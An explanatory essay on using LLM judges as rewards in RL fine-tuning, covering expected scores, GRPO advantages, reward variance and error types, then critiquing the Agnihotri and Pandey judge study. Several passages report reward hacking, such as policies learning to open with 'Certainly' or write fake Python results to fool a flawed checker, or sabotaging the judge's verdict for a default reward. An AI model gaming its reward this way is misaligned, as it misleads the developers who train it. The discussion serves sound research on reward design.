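Some replies contain no verdict. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges, after supervised fine-tuning, failed to stop or repeated themselves in 5–10% of replies. Reinforcement learning brought this below 1%. If failures are independent, a 5% rate means that 34% of groups of eight answers have at least one missing verdict, and a 1% rate means that 8% do.

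When the judge's reply contains no readable verdict, retrying is probably the best response, but a judge at temperature 0 will usually repeat the same broken reply, so the retry needs some randomness or a reworded prompt. The program can also leave the answer out of the group. Assigning a default reward is riskier. If the default is zero, a good answer with a missing verdict looks like the worst in its group, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it. A default of 5 out of 10 lets a policy whose answer would otherwise score 3 gain reward by writing text that keeps the judge from returning a readable verdict.

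### The expected score

A stated score hides how close the judge came to writing a different one. The program can recover this from a single call by averaging over the digits, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of taking the likeliest:

$$\hat s=\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability of the score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed scores sum to 1. If the judge gives "7" a probability of 0.54 and "8" a probability of 0.36, with the other 0.10 on tokens that aren't scores, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.4.

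Suppose two answers both get a 7:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Stated score | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.9 |

Stated scores give the algorithm no basis for preferring A. Expected scores put A ahead by half a point and still require only one pass through the judge. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used expected scores as the reward in their training runs. Their scale of 0 to 9 also keeps every score to a single digit. On a scale of 1 to 10, many models write 10 as two tokens, so the program needs a way to distinguish a score of 1 from the start of a 10.

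The half-point lead can reflect a real preference. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The expected score picked the answer people preferred more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale without explanations, the most likely score tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within those ties, the expected score favoured the answer people preferred about 70% of the time, so the judges had usable preferences that the stated scores concealed. A finer scale with 99 possible scores was a poor substitute for the expected score, because the tie rates were still 20% and 24%.

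In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat stated ones. The best score range varied between judges and datasets, so a developer has to find it by testing.

Expected scores work less well when the judge writes a rationale before scoring. In Wang and colleagues' pointwise test, doing so reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. The rationale mostly determines the score before the judge writes the digit, so the expected score is close to the stated one. The remaining uncertainty is in which rationale the judge writes. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges at temperature 0.7, so a second call on the same answer could produce different reasoning and a different expected score.

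Theory also supports averaging. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best prediction of a human score, by either squared error or correlation, is the true mean of the scores the answer could receive, given what the judge has read and written. A judge's token probabilities approximate this mean only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the answers to which the judge gives a 40% chance of an 8 deserve one.

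The same method works for yes/no questions:

$$r=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

With probabilities of 0.72 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", the reward is 0.9. A program that reads only the word would give a reward of 1 both to this answer and to one that barely passed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers use only 0 and 1 to make hacking harder. That seems reasonable, because a policy rewarded by probability can increase its reward by making the judge slightly surer, for example with a more confident tone, even when the verdict doesn't change.

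### Turning comparisons into numbers

A pairwise judge returns a winner, so the program has to construct a score. Liu and colleagues compared all the answers in a group with one another and rewarded each with its share of wins:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i\text{ beats }y_j\,]$$

$G$ is the number of answers, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $y_i$ wins and 0 otherwise. An answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

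Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. (The paper gives it as zero, which is right only after subtracting the average.) The average training reward doesn't measure whether the policy is improving, because it would be the same for eight excellent answers as for eight terrible ones. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's during validation.

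This method requires a lot of computation. Eight answers make 28 pairs to compare, while a pointwise judge needs only eight calls, and Liu and colleagues estimate that training took about six times as long on the same hardware. The method can also lose information when the judge is inconsistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get the same share of wins.

Comparing every answer with one fixed reference answer needs only eight calls and shows whether the policy is improving. But the reference must be about as good as the policy. If it is much better, all eight answers lose, and if the policy overtakes it, all eight win. In both cases the rewards are identical, so the policy learns nothing from them.

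Pairwise judges also tend to favour a position, often the answer they read first. Wang and colleagues asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged. Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B 60% when B comes first. Each time it picks whichever answer came first, so the two written verdicts cancel out. The probabilities keep a preference for A:

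$$\frac{0.80+(1-0.60)}{2}=0.60$$

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random needs no extra calls and stops position bias from always favoring the same answer, but each verdict is still distorted.

### The group-relative advantage

GRPO doesn't use these rewards as they stand. It converts each one into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

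$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As in PPO, the sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. If a judge scores every answer to a question one point too low, the advantages stay the same because the subtraction cancels the error. Doubling all the scores also leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

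With pass/fail rewards, the advantage of an accepted answer depends only on how many others the judge accepted. For a group of eight, with the usual sample standard deviation, Lyu and colleagues give it as

$$A_{\text{accepted}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share accepted. The advantages of rejected answers follow, since all eight must sum to zero:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
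|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | – | no update |

A lone accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted answers gets about 0.54. This makes sense if the judge is right, because a rare success on a hard question deserves more reinforcement than a routine one. But a false acceptance also has the largest effect on hard questions, which matters a good deal for the loopholes a policy finds.

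Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. If seven wrong answers to the question that the policy can't solve get 0.32 and an eighth, slightly clearer, gets 0.34, the eighth has an advantage of 2.47, the same as the only correct answer in a pass/fail group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. With this variant, the clearer wrong answer would have an advantage of 0.0175 and the lone correct answer 0.875.

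When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the compute spent on writing and judging those answers is wasted. Another variant, DAPO, filters such groups out. Judges with coarse scores often produce these ties. If a judge gives 90% of a policy's answers a score of 9 and the rest a 10, 43% of groups will be tied. If 97% of answers score 9, 78% of groups will be tied.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

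Developers usually choose a judge or reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so scoring a good answer 9.01 and a bad one 9.00 counts the same as scoring them 9 and 2.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, asked how much the distance between scores matters for training. They measure it by the reward variance:

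$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Pairs that the policy would rarely write contribute almost nothing. A judge can therefore separate expert answers from gibberish perfectly and still produce near-zero variance for a policy that writes only mediocre answers.

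The gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction and strength of the ideal update, shows why variance matters:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each answer pushes the policy in proportion to the gap between its reward and the average, $\bar r$. If all the likely answers earn nearly the same, every push is weak. A weak start wouldn't matter much if the gradient soon grew, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly. Their main theorem is that the time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount $\gamma$ is at least

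$$t_\gamma=\Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy at the start and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to the reward used in training and also to true quality, so the policy can't be improving quickly in a way that the judge fails to notice.

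The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The constant also depends on the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee that the model learns quickly, let alone that it learns the right thing.

Two further theorems use a simpler policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer. The first is that, for any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it faster. The inaccurate model gets nearly every comparison wrong but gives one good answer a far higher reward than the rest, which is enough to make the policy converge on that answer. The second is that which of two reward models is better can depend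 on the starting policy.

The experiments were more realistic. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and let a strong existing reward model stand in for true quality. They then trained weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and made one perfectly accurate model artificially by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale:

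| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward model improved true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the weaker models worked better than training on the true scores. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and a slightly negative correlation with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built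 to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation may not hold generally.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the weaker reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited their errors. In another experiment, a public reward model with high variance and low accuracy produced the biggest rise in its own scores, but true quality did not rise to match.

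A judge that ties most answers has low variance, so the theorem applies to it directly. GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation, which scales near-ties up to full-size differences. This division has no effect on exact ties, and when two scores differ only by noise, it amplifies the noise. Expected scores break the exact ties, which helps if the small differences reflect quality. The 70% that Wang and colleagues found within ties is encouraging but far from perfect.

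### Random errors and systematic errors

Errors in the order of the scores can be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect training very differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is equally likely for all answers of the same true quality, whatever the question. An error is systematic if it depends on the text, as when a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error by writing that word, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

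For random errors with pass/fail rewards, let $r^*$ be the correct verdict and $\tilde r$ the judge's. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

A judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has $J = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. Good answers still receive more reward on average, but the gap is half what a perfect judge would give. Comparing answers within a group removes the baseline of 0.3 that good and bad answers share.

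Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. If $p$ is the probability that the policy writes a bad answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their model

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\dot p$ is the rate at which $p$ changes. When $J$ is positive, bad answers disappear over time, and more noise only slows this. When $J$ is zero, the policy doesn't change on average, and when $J$ is negative, it gets steadily worse. This model leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and requires that the policy already writes a good answer occasionally.

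Training runs are finite, so slower learning can still produce a worse policy. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, training without noise scored 20.8. With noise at $J=0.3$, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, although the theory treats these two cases as nearly equivalent. Policies also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, which the survey also covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of questions' rewards flipped, against 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still well above zero, at 0.4.

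It also matters whether the errors fall on single answers or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped all the rewards in a group at once with probability $p$. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage becomes $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, or 60% of it when $p$ is 0.2. At that rate, Qwen3-8B finished within a percentage point of the noise-free runs on programming problems, though the confidence interval included a loss of almost three points. At a rate of 10%, flipping single answers did more damage than flipping whole groups, though most of these comparisons had only two runs. One wrong verdict changes the order within the group, and the normalisation can then magnify the error.

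Systematic errors are harder for training to overcome. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw. Some flaws made the checker reject correct answers. In the extreme case, it rejected every correct answer in English, but the models still learned. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B confused the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Training took longer, but the models still had to answer correctly to receive any reward.

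False acceptances were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a clean checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and training reinforced this habit instead of real arithmetic. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it appeared in correct or incorrect answers.

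Under a strict reading of the definition, every error a judge makes at temperature 0 is systematic, because its verdict depends only on the text. In practice, odd details that a policy can't easily reproduce trigger many of these errors, which therefore behave much like noise. Egashira and colleagues also found that a false acceptance the policy couldn't exploit only delayed learning. The dangerous errors are overly generous verdicts triggered by text that the policy can write often.

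### What to expect from the three judges

No one derived these results for prompted judges or adapters in particular, so their application to the three kinds is partly guesswork.

A policy should learn most slowly from a zero-shot judge with stated scores, since nothing in the judge's construction makes it spread out its scores for that particular policy's answers. The Qwen3 judges that put most of their mathematics scores close to 10 are an example. Expected scores should partly fix this without any labels, but they won't correct a wrong ranking. If the underlying model overrates long or confident answers, their expected scores will also be too high, possibly in finer gradations.

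Demonstrations could help on both counts. An example of an answer marked 4 makes the judge more likely to use the lower part of the scale, which raises the variance of its scores, and a well-chosen example can correct a recurring mistake. But the same eight examples accompany every answer in the run, so any errors they introduce will be systematic.

In theory, a LoRA judge is the most promising option, because the developer can train it on the policy's own answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on such answers doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on them, but lowered accuracy on other models' answers. An adapter trained on a general preference dataset may therefore score higher on a benchmark but train the policy less effectively. The advantage of using the policy's own answers should also fade as the policy moves away from those in the training data. The experiment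 used scalar reward models, and an adapter that writes its verdicts as text might behave differently.

The size of these effects has to be measured. A developer can sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy, count the ties and check the judge's ranking against human labels. This seems well worth doing, but it describes the judge only at the first step of training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one on either side. When they halved this range so that it accepted near misses on one side only, the checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up worse.

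## The study that ran all three judges in one training loop

Agnihotri and Pandey (2025), in *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges*, trained a policy against each kind of judge in the same loop. The policy trained with the LoRA judge solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65% for the few-shot judge and 48% for the zero-shot judge. Theory suggests the same order. These figures are much less informative than they look, mainly because the study doesn't give the policy's score before training, and a well-known 7-billion-parameter model already scored about 92% without this training.

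### One underlying model, three ways to steer it

Agnihotri and Pandey wanted an alternative to reward models, which they say often need tens of billions of parameters and an offline stage of preference training. They built their three main judges on Qwen2.5-7B. The zero-shot judge had a one-line rubric in JSON, and the few-shot judge had the rubric and six demonstrations. For the LoRA judge, they trained a rank-16 adapter on 10,000 preference pairs. Each judge then supplied the rewards while PPO trained a 7B policy on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. They scored the finished policies by exact match, which required the final number to equal the reference answer.

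This design is sensible because the judges share an underlying model, so a difference between the trained policies should come from how the developer steered the judge rather than from one judge being larger or newer. Most comparisons of prompted and trained judges change several things at once.

Some of the study's details are inconsistent. It reports that the adapter has 0.8% of the model's parameters, but a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 0.53%, and covering fewer matrices would make it smaller. Reaching 0.8% would take a rank of about 24. This discrepancy hardly matters by itself, but the study has others that do.

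### The results

Agnihotri and Pandey also tested the judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the judge has to pick the better one.

| Judge on Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench accuracy | Policy's GSM8K score after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 91.5% | 48% |
| Few-shot, six demonstrations | 93.5% | 65% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 95.5% | 92% |

Adding six demonstrations to the rubric raised the judge's accuracy by two points. Agnihotri and Pandey attribute most of the benefit of few-shot prompting to these six examples, based on ablations that compare versions of the judge with parts added or removed. The LoRA adapter added another two points, so the LoRA judge made a little over half as many errors as the zero-shot judge. With 3,000 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus one point, so the gains are probably larger than chance would produce,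 if the reported totals are right.

The study's headline accuracy of 96.2% comes from a LoRA judge on Qwen3-8B, although the abstract attributes it to a 7B judge. The best judge on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and slightly smaller model, scored 95.5%.

It's odd that such small gains in the judge's accuracy came with such large gains in the policy's mathematics score. The few-shot judge got perhaps 60 more pairs right out of 3,000 than the zero-shot judge, and the policy's score rose by 17 points. An equal gain in accuracy from the adapter came with a rise of 27 points. Agnihotri and Pandey also say that the adapter helped most with safety and with Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where the worse answer is designed to look good. Neither category mainly tests whether a calculation is correct.

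This pattern is possible because a judge's overall accuracy needn't track the quality of the policies it trains. In repeated experiments, Alibaba's Qwen team found that reward-model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well the trained policies would perform (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*). The adapter might have changed something that RewardBench doesn't measure, such as the gap between the judge's scores for two similar solutions. If the zero-shot judge's scores were too close together, the policy would learn very little from them and should finish close to its starting score, so that score is essential for checking this explanation.

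### Where did the policy start?

The abstract describes the policy only as a "7B actor", and the study gives no GSM8K score for it before PPO. The likely candidate is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is from the same family as the judges. That model scored 91.6% on GSM8K in Alibaba's own tests. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the difference between 91.6% and 92% is about five problems.

If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the policy and its starting score was close to Alibaba's figure, then training against the LoRA judge left its score about where it began, training against the few-shot judge lowered it by 27 points, and training against the zero-shot judge lowered it by 44 points, to 48%. That would be slightly worse than the smallest instruction-tuned model in the family, which has half a billion parameters and scored 49.6% in Alibaba's tests.

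Other starting points give quite different stories. All but the 76% in this table come from Alibaba's report:

| Possible starting policy | GSM8K before PPO | Change with zero-shot judge | Change with few-shot judge | Change with LoRA judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's tests | 91.6% | −43.6 | −26.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different test set-up | 76% | −28 | −11 | +16 |
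| Qwen2.5-7B base model | 85.4% | −37.4 | −20.4 | +6.6 |
| Mistral-7B base model | 36.2% | +11.8 | +28.8 | +55.8 |

The 76% is the starting score in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, which used the same instruction-tuned model. Prompts, answer formats and the program that extracts the final number can all affect a GSM8K score, so 91.6% may not be the starting score in Agnihotri and Pandey's set-up. If the policy started at 76%, training with the LoRA judge would have produced a real gain of 16 points, while training with the prompted judges would still have made the policy worse.

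All three judges improved the policy only if it started as a much weaker model, such as Mistral-7B. The LoRA judge would then have raised its score by 56 points, a remarkable gain for a single PPO run with rewards from a 7B judge. I would expect a study with that result to report the score before training, since the gain would be far more impressive than the final 92%.

It's also hard to see how a judge that picks the better answer 91.5% of the time could cut a policy's score in half. Random errors should only slow learning, so a large fall suggests systematic errors, as with the arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing "python". The judge could consistently prefer long, confident solutions with wrong totals. Or the policy may have kept solving the problems but stopped writing the final number in the format the exact-match program required. Reading a few dozen of the failed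 answers would probably show which happened.

Measuring the policy's GSM8K score before training would have taken only one evaluation. Without that score, the GSM8K results support at most a ranking of the judges and don't show whether any of them improved the policy.

### The 70B model it beat

Agnihotri and Pandey compare their 7B policy's 92% with 61.8% for what they call the top 70B DPO baseline. This 30-point gap is not strong evidence for online training with a judge, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 91.6%, would beat the same baseline by almost as much before any PPO.

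Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported the 61.8% in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* as a weak comparison for their own method. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, which solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems. They had it write 30 solutions to each training problem, checked the final answers against the dataset, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, ten pairs per problem. Plain DPO on 55,000 to 60,000 of these pairs raised the score to 61.8%. Training the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions did slightly better, at 63.5%.

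Pang and colleagues had an explanation for why plain DPO did so little. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the correct and the incorrect solution, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. They added a term for the correct solution itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{M_t(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{M_t(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

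Here $y_w$ is a correct solution, $y_l$ an incorrect one, $M_\theta$ the model being trained and $M_t$ the model at the start of the round. $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution. Pang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the correct solution by 5 and that of the incorrect one by 20. The difference is 15, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1.5, so the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.20. This is a clear improvement under DPO, although the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the correct solution. The last term penalises the drop in the correct solution's log-probability. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the correct solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term.

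With that term, one round of training on the same pairs reached 73.1%. Three more rounds, each using fresh solutions from the updated model, gave 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. The figure Agnihotri and Pandey quote is therefore 20 points below the best result for the same model in the same paper.

| Model and training | GSM8K |
|---|---:|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, no further training | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, plain DPO | 61.8% |
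| Llama-2-70B-Chat, imitation of human solutions | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, DPO with the extra term, four rounds | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 91.6% |
| Agnihotri and Pandey's 7B policy, LoRA judge | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, no further training | 95.8% |

Llama 2 was also old by June 2025. The Qwen team trained its models on 18 trillion tokens, including the data from its specialised mathematics models, so it isn't surprising that the 7B version outperformed a 70B model from the year before. Its 72B instruction-tuned model, whose training included a DPO stage, scored 95.8%. If any large model trained partly with DPO counts as a baseline, 61.8% was far from the highest score.

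The comparison is fair in some respects, since Pang and colleagues built their pairs from known correct answers, and a judge is useful because it can work without them. But a fair test of online PPO against DPO would start both from the same policy. Comparing a Llama 2 model with a 7B policy of unknown starting ability mostly compares the policies rather than the training methods.

### Does it remove the offline phase?

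The claim that a plug-and-play judge removes the need for offline preference training holds for a developer who can download a ready-made model, but the model's maker still has to do that work. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on more than a million example responses and about 150,000 DPO pairs, then trained it online against a reward model built from human and automatic preference labels. Agnihotri and Pandey's judges are meant to replace a reward model, but they probably owe some of their ability to this training, which used one.

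The best of the three judges also needed 10,000 more pairs. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 a label, new labels for all of them would cost about $6,700, which is cheap by the standards of the field. But training the judge on them is still an offline phase of preference tuning.

### The RewardBench totals

The accuracy figures have problems of their own. RewardBench divides its pairs into four slices: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The usual overall score is the plain average of the four. Alibaba's report, for example, lists slice scores and totals for four reward models, and each total equals the plain average to within 0.02 points. Agnihotri and Pandey's totals don't:

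| LoRA judge | Reported total | Average of its four slices | Reported lead over the best rival (95.1) | Lead using the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 94.6 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 95.25 | +1.1 | +0.15 |

On the plain average, the Qwen2.5-7B judge scores below the best specialised reward model in the comparison. The Qwen3-8B judge still scores higher than that model, but only by the equivalent of about five pairs in 3,000, which is well within chance. The few-shot judge's gain from demonstrations also shrinks, from 2.0 points in the reported totals to 1.5 points when averaged over the four slices.

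Agnihotri and Pandey may have weighted the slices by their number of pairs. That could raise the totals if the judges did better on the larger slices, but weighted totals can't be compared with a rival's plain average. Either way, the claim to beat every reward model of 27 to 70 billion parameters depends on which average one uses.

The adapter's training data are a bigger worry. They include 5,000 pairs from "RewardBench-train", but RewardBench is a test set, and the study describes it as having only 3,000 pairs. The name might refer to a separate collection of similar pairs. Or the researchers may have counted each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, so that 5,000 examples came from 2,500 pairs. In that case, they would have trained the adapter on most of the benchmark and then reported its accuracy on the same benchmark.

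Any overlap would inflate the LoRA judges' 95.5% and 96.2% but not the zero-shot judge's score, because that judge had no training pairs. It would therefore exaggerate the difference the study set out to measure. Overlap would explain less of the GSM8K results, since recognising a memorised pair doesn't help a judge grade a policy's new solutions.

The zero-shot figure is also surprisingly high. Agnihotri and Pandey report that a general 7B model with a one-line rubric matches Alibaba's 72B reward model from the same family, which scored 91.59 on RewardBench.

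### From a pairwise prompt to a PPO reward

RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, and the study's judging prompt has the same form. PPO, however, requires a numerical reward for a single answer. Agnihotri and Pandey don't explain how they converted the comparison into a number, and the possible methods would result in quite different experiments.

They may have shown the judge one answer and asked for a score. In that case, the RewardBench accuracies measure a different task from the one the judge performed in training. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which tested language-model judges on jobs normally done by reward models, suggests that the difference is large. When judges had to pick the best of several candidate answers, comparing them in pairs was promising in some subjects, while rating each one separately worked much worse. The judges' written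 reasoning was also too weak to improve their verdicts much, especially in mathematics and programming. A zero-shot judge with 91.5% accuracy on pairs might therefore grade single GSM8K solutions poorly, which could explain some of the gap between the three policies. Demonstrations and an adapter would then help mainly by teaching the judge to use a scale.

Alternatively, they could have compared each of the policy's solutions with a fixed reference, most obviously the human-written solution that GSM8K provides for every problem. But a judge that sees the human solution can just check whether the final numbers match. The policy's 92% would then be weak evidence of how well the judge grades answers without being given the correct one, which is when developers most need a judge.

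They could also have compared the policy's solutions with one another, as Liu and colleagues did. This would match the RewardBench task most closely, but it would reward the better of two wrong solutions as if it were good.

Another complication is that the rubric gives correctness only 35% of the weight. A wrong solution that the judge rates as safe, well reasoned, factual and clear earns 0.65, while a correct solution with the same ratings earns 1. If the judge misses the error, both earn 1 and the reward doesn't favor the correct one.

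#### The adapter's loss

Agnihotri and Pandey's formula for training the adapter is also puzzling. A judge that writes verdicts normally learns to make the correct verdict more likely after reading both answers. The study's loss instead uses the likelihood of the answers themselves, such as $\pi(y_A\mid x)$, the probability that the model would write answer A in reply to the prompt $x$.

A loss based on these quantities trains the model to write answers, much as DPO does. It could make the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people prefer, and it might improve the model's verdicts as a side effect, but it doesn't train on verdicts directly. The likelihoods could themselves serve as a score, but then the reward wouldn't come from the JSON rubric, and much of the argument for an adjustable, readable judge would no longer apply.

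This may be only a mistake in the write-up, and the code may use the standard method. Even so, anyone reproducing the LoRA judge would have to guess whether the 92% came from the method as described or the standard one.

### Explanations that resemble human ones

Agnihotri and Pandey also tested whether the judges give the same reasons as people. They introduced HH-Rationales, which adds human-written justifications to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant replies. GPT-4 rated how similar each judge's explanation was to the human one. The LoRA judge averaged about 9 out of 10 and the zero-shot judge about 5.

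Some of this difference could come from style. A zero-shot judge writes explanations in the style its developers trained into it, while human annotators often write a sentence or two in a recognisable format. If the adapter's training included explanations like these, it would learn the format quickly, and GPT-4 might raise its scores for that. EnGRICH's verifier avoids much of this problem by checking specific points. Another simple control would be to have GPT-4 compare the LoRA judge's explanations with human explanations of *different* pairs. If those mismatched explanations still scored 7 out of 10, most of the similarity would be unrelated to the answers being judged.

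Even if the content really matched, that wouldn't show that the stated reasons produced the judge's verdict. Only the judge's score affects the policy's training, and the test doesn't show whether judges with more human-like explanations give better scores.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

The ordering of the three judges is the study's most reliable result. It doesn't depend on the 70B baseline or on whether the adapter beat the best reward model. The ordering is also the same on RewardBench and GSM8K, although the suspect training data make the RewardBench result weaker evidence.

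However, Agnihotri and Pandey don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, and PPO runs can differ a lot. If the judge made no difference, the three policies would still come out in the expected order one time in six by chance. The gaps of 17 and 27 points are too large to be sampling error in the GSM8K test, but a run that went wrong for some unrelated reason could have produced them. Two or three seeds per judge would have made this much less of a concern.

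The study also lacks a run with exact-match rewards. GSM8K has known answers, so a program could have rewarded the same policy for correct final numbers. If that run had also reached 92%, the LoRA judge would look like an excellent substitute for a perfect checker, but a result of 96% would have meant that the judge's errors measurably lowered the policy's accuracy.

The study's main claim is that a small judge can replace a specialised reward model, but it didn't train any policy against such a model. The two are compared only on RewardBench, where the LoRA judge's lead is doubtful. In the Qwen team's experience, RewardBench is also a poor guide to training results. The average rewards during PPO don't show how good the trained policies are, because each judge scores by its own standard. A policy that averages 0.8 from a lenient judge may be worse than one that averages 0.6 from a strict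 judge.

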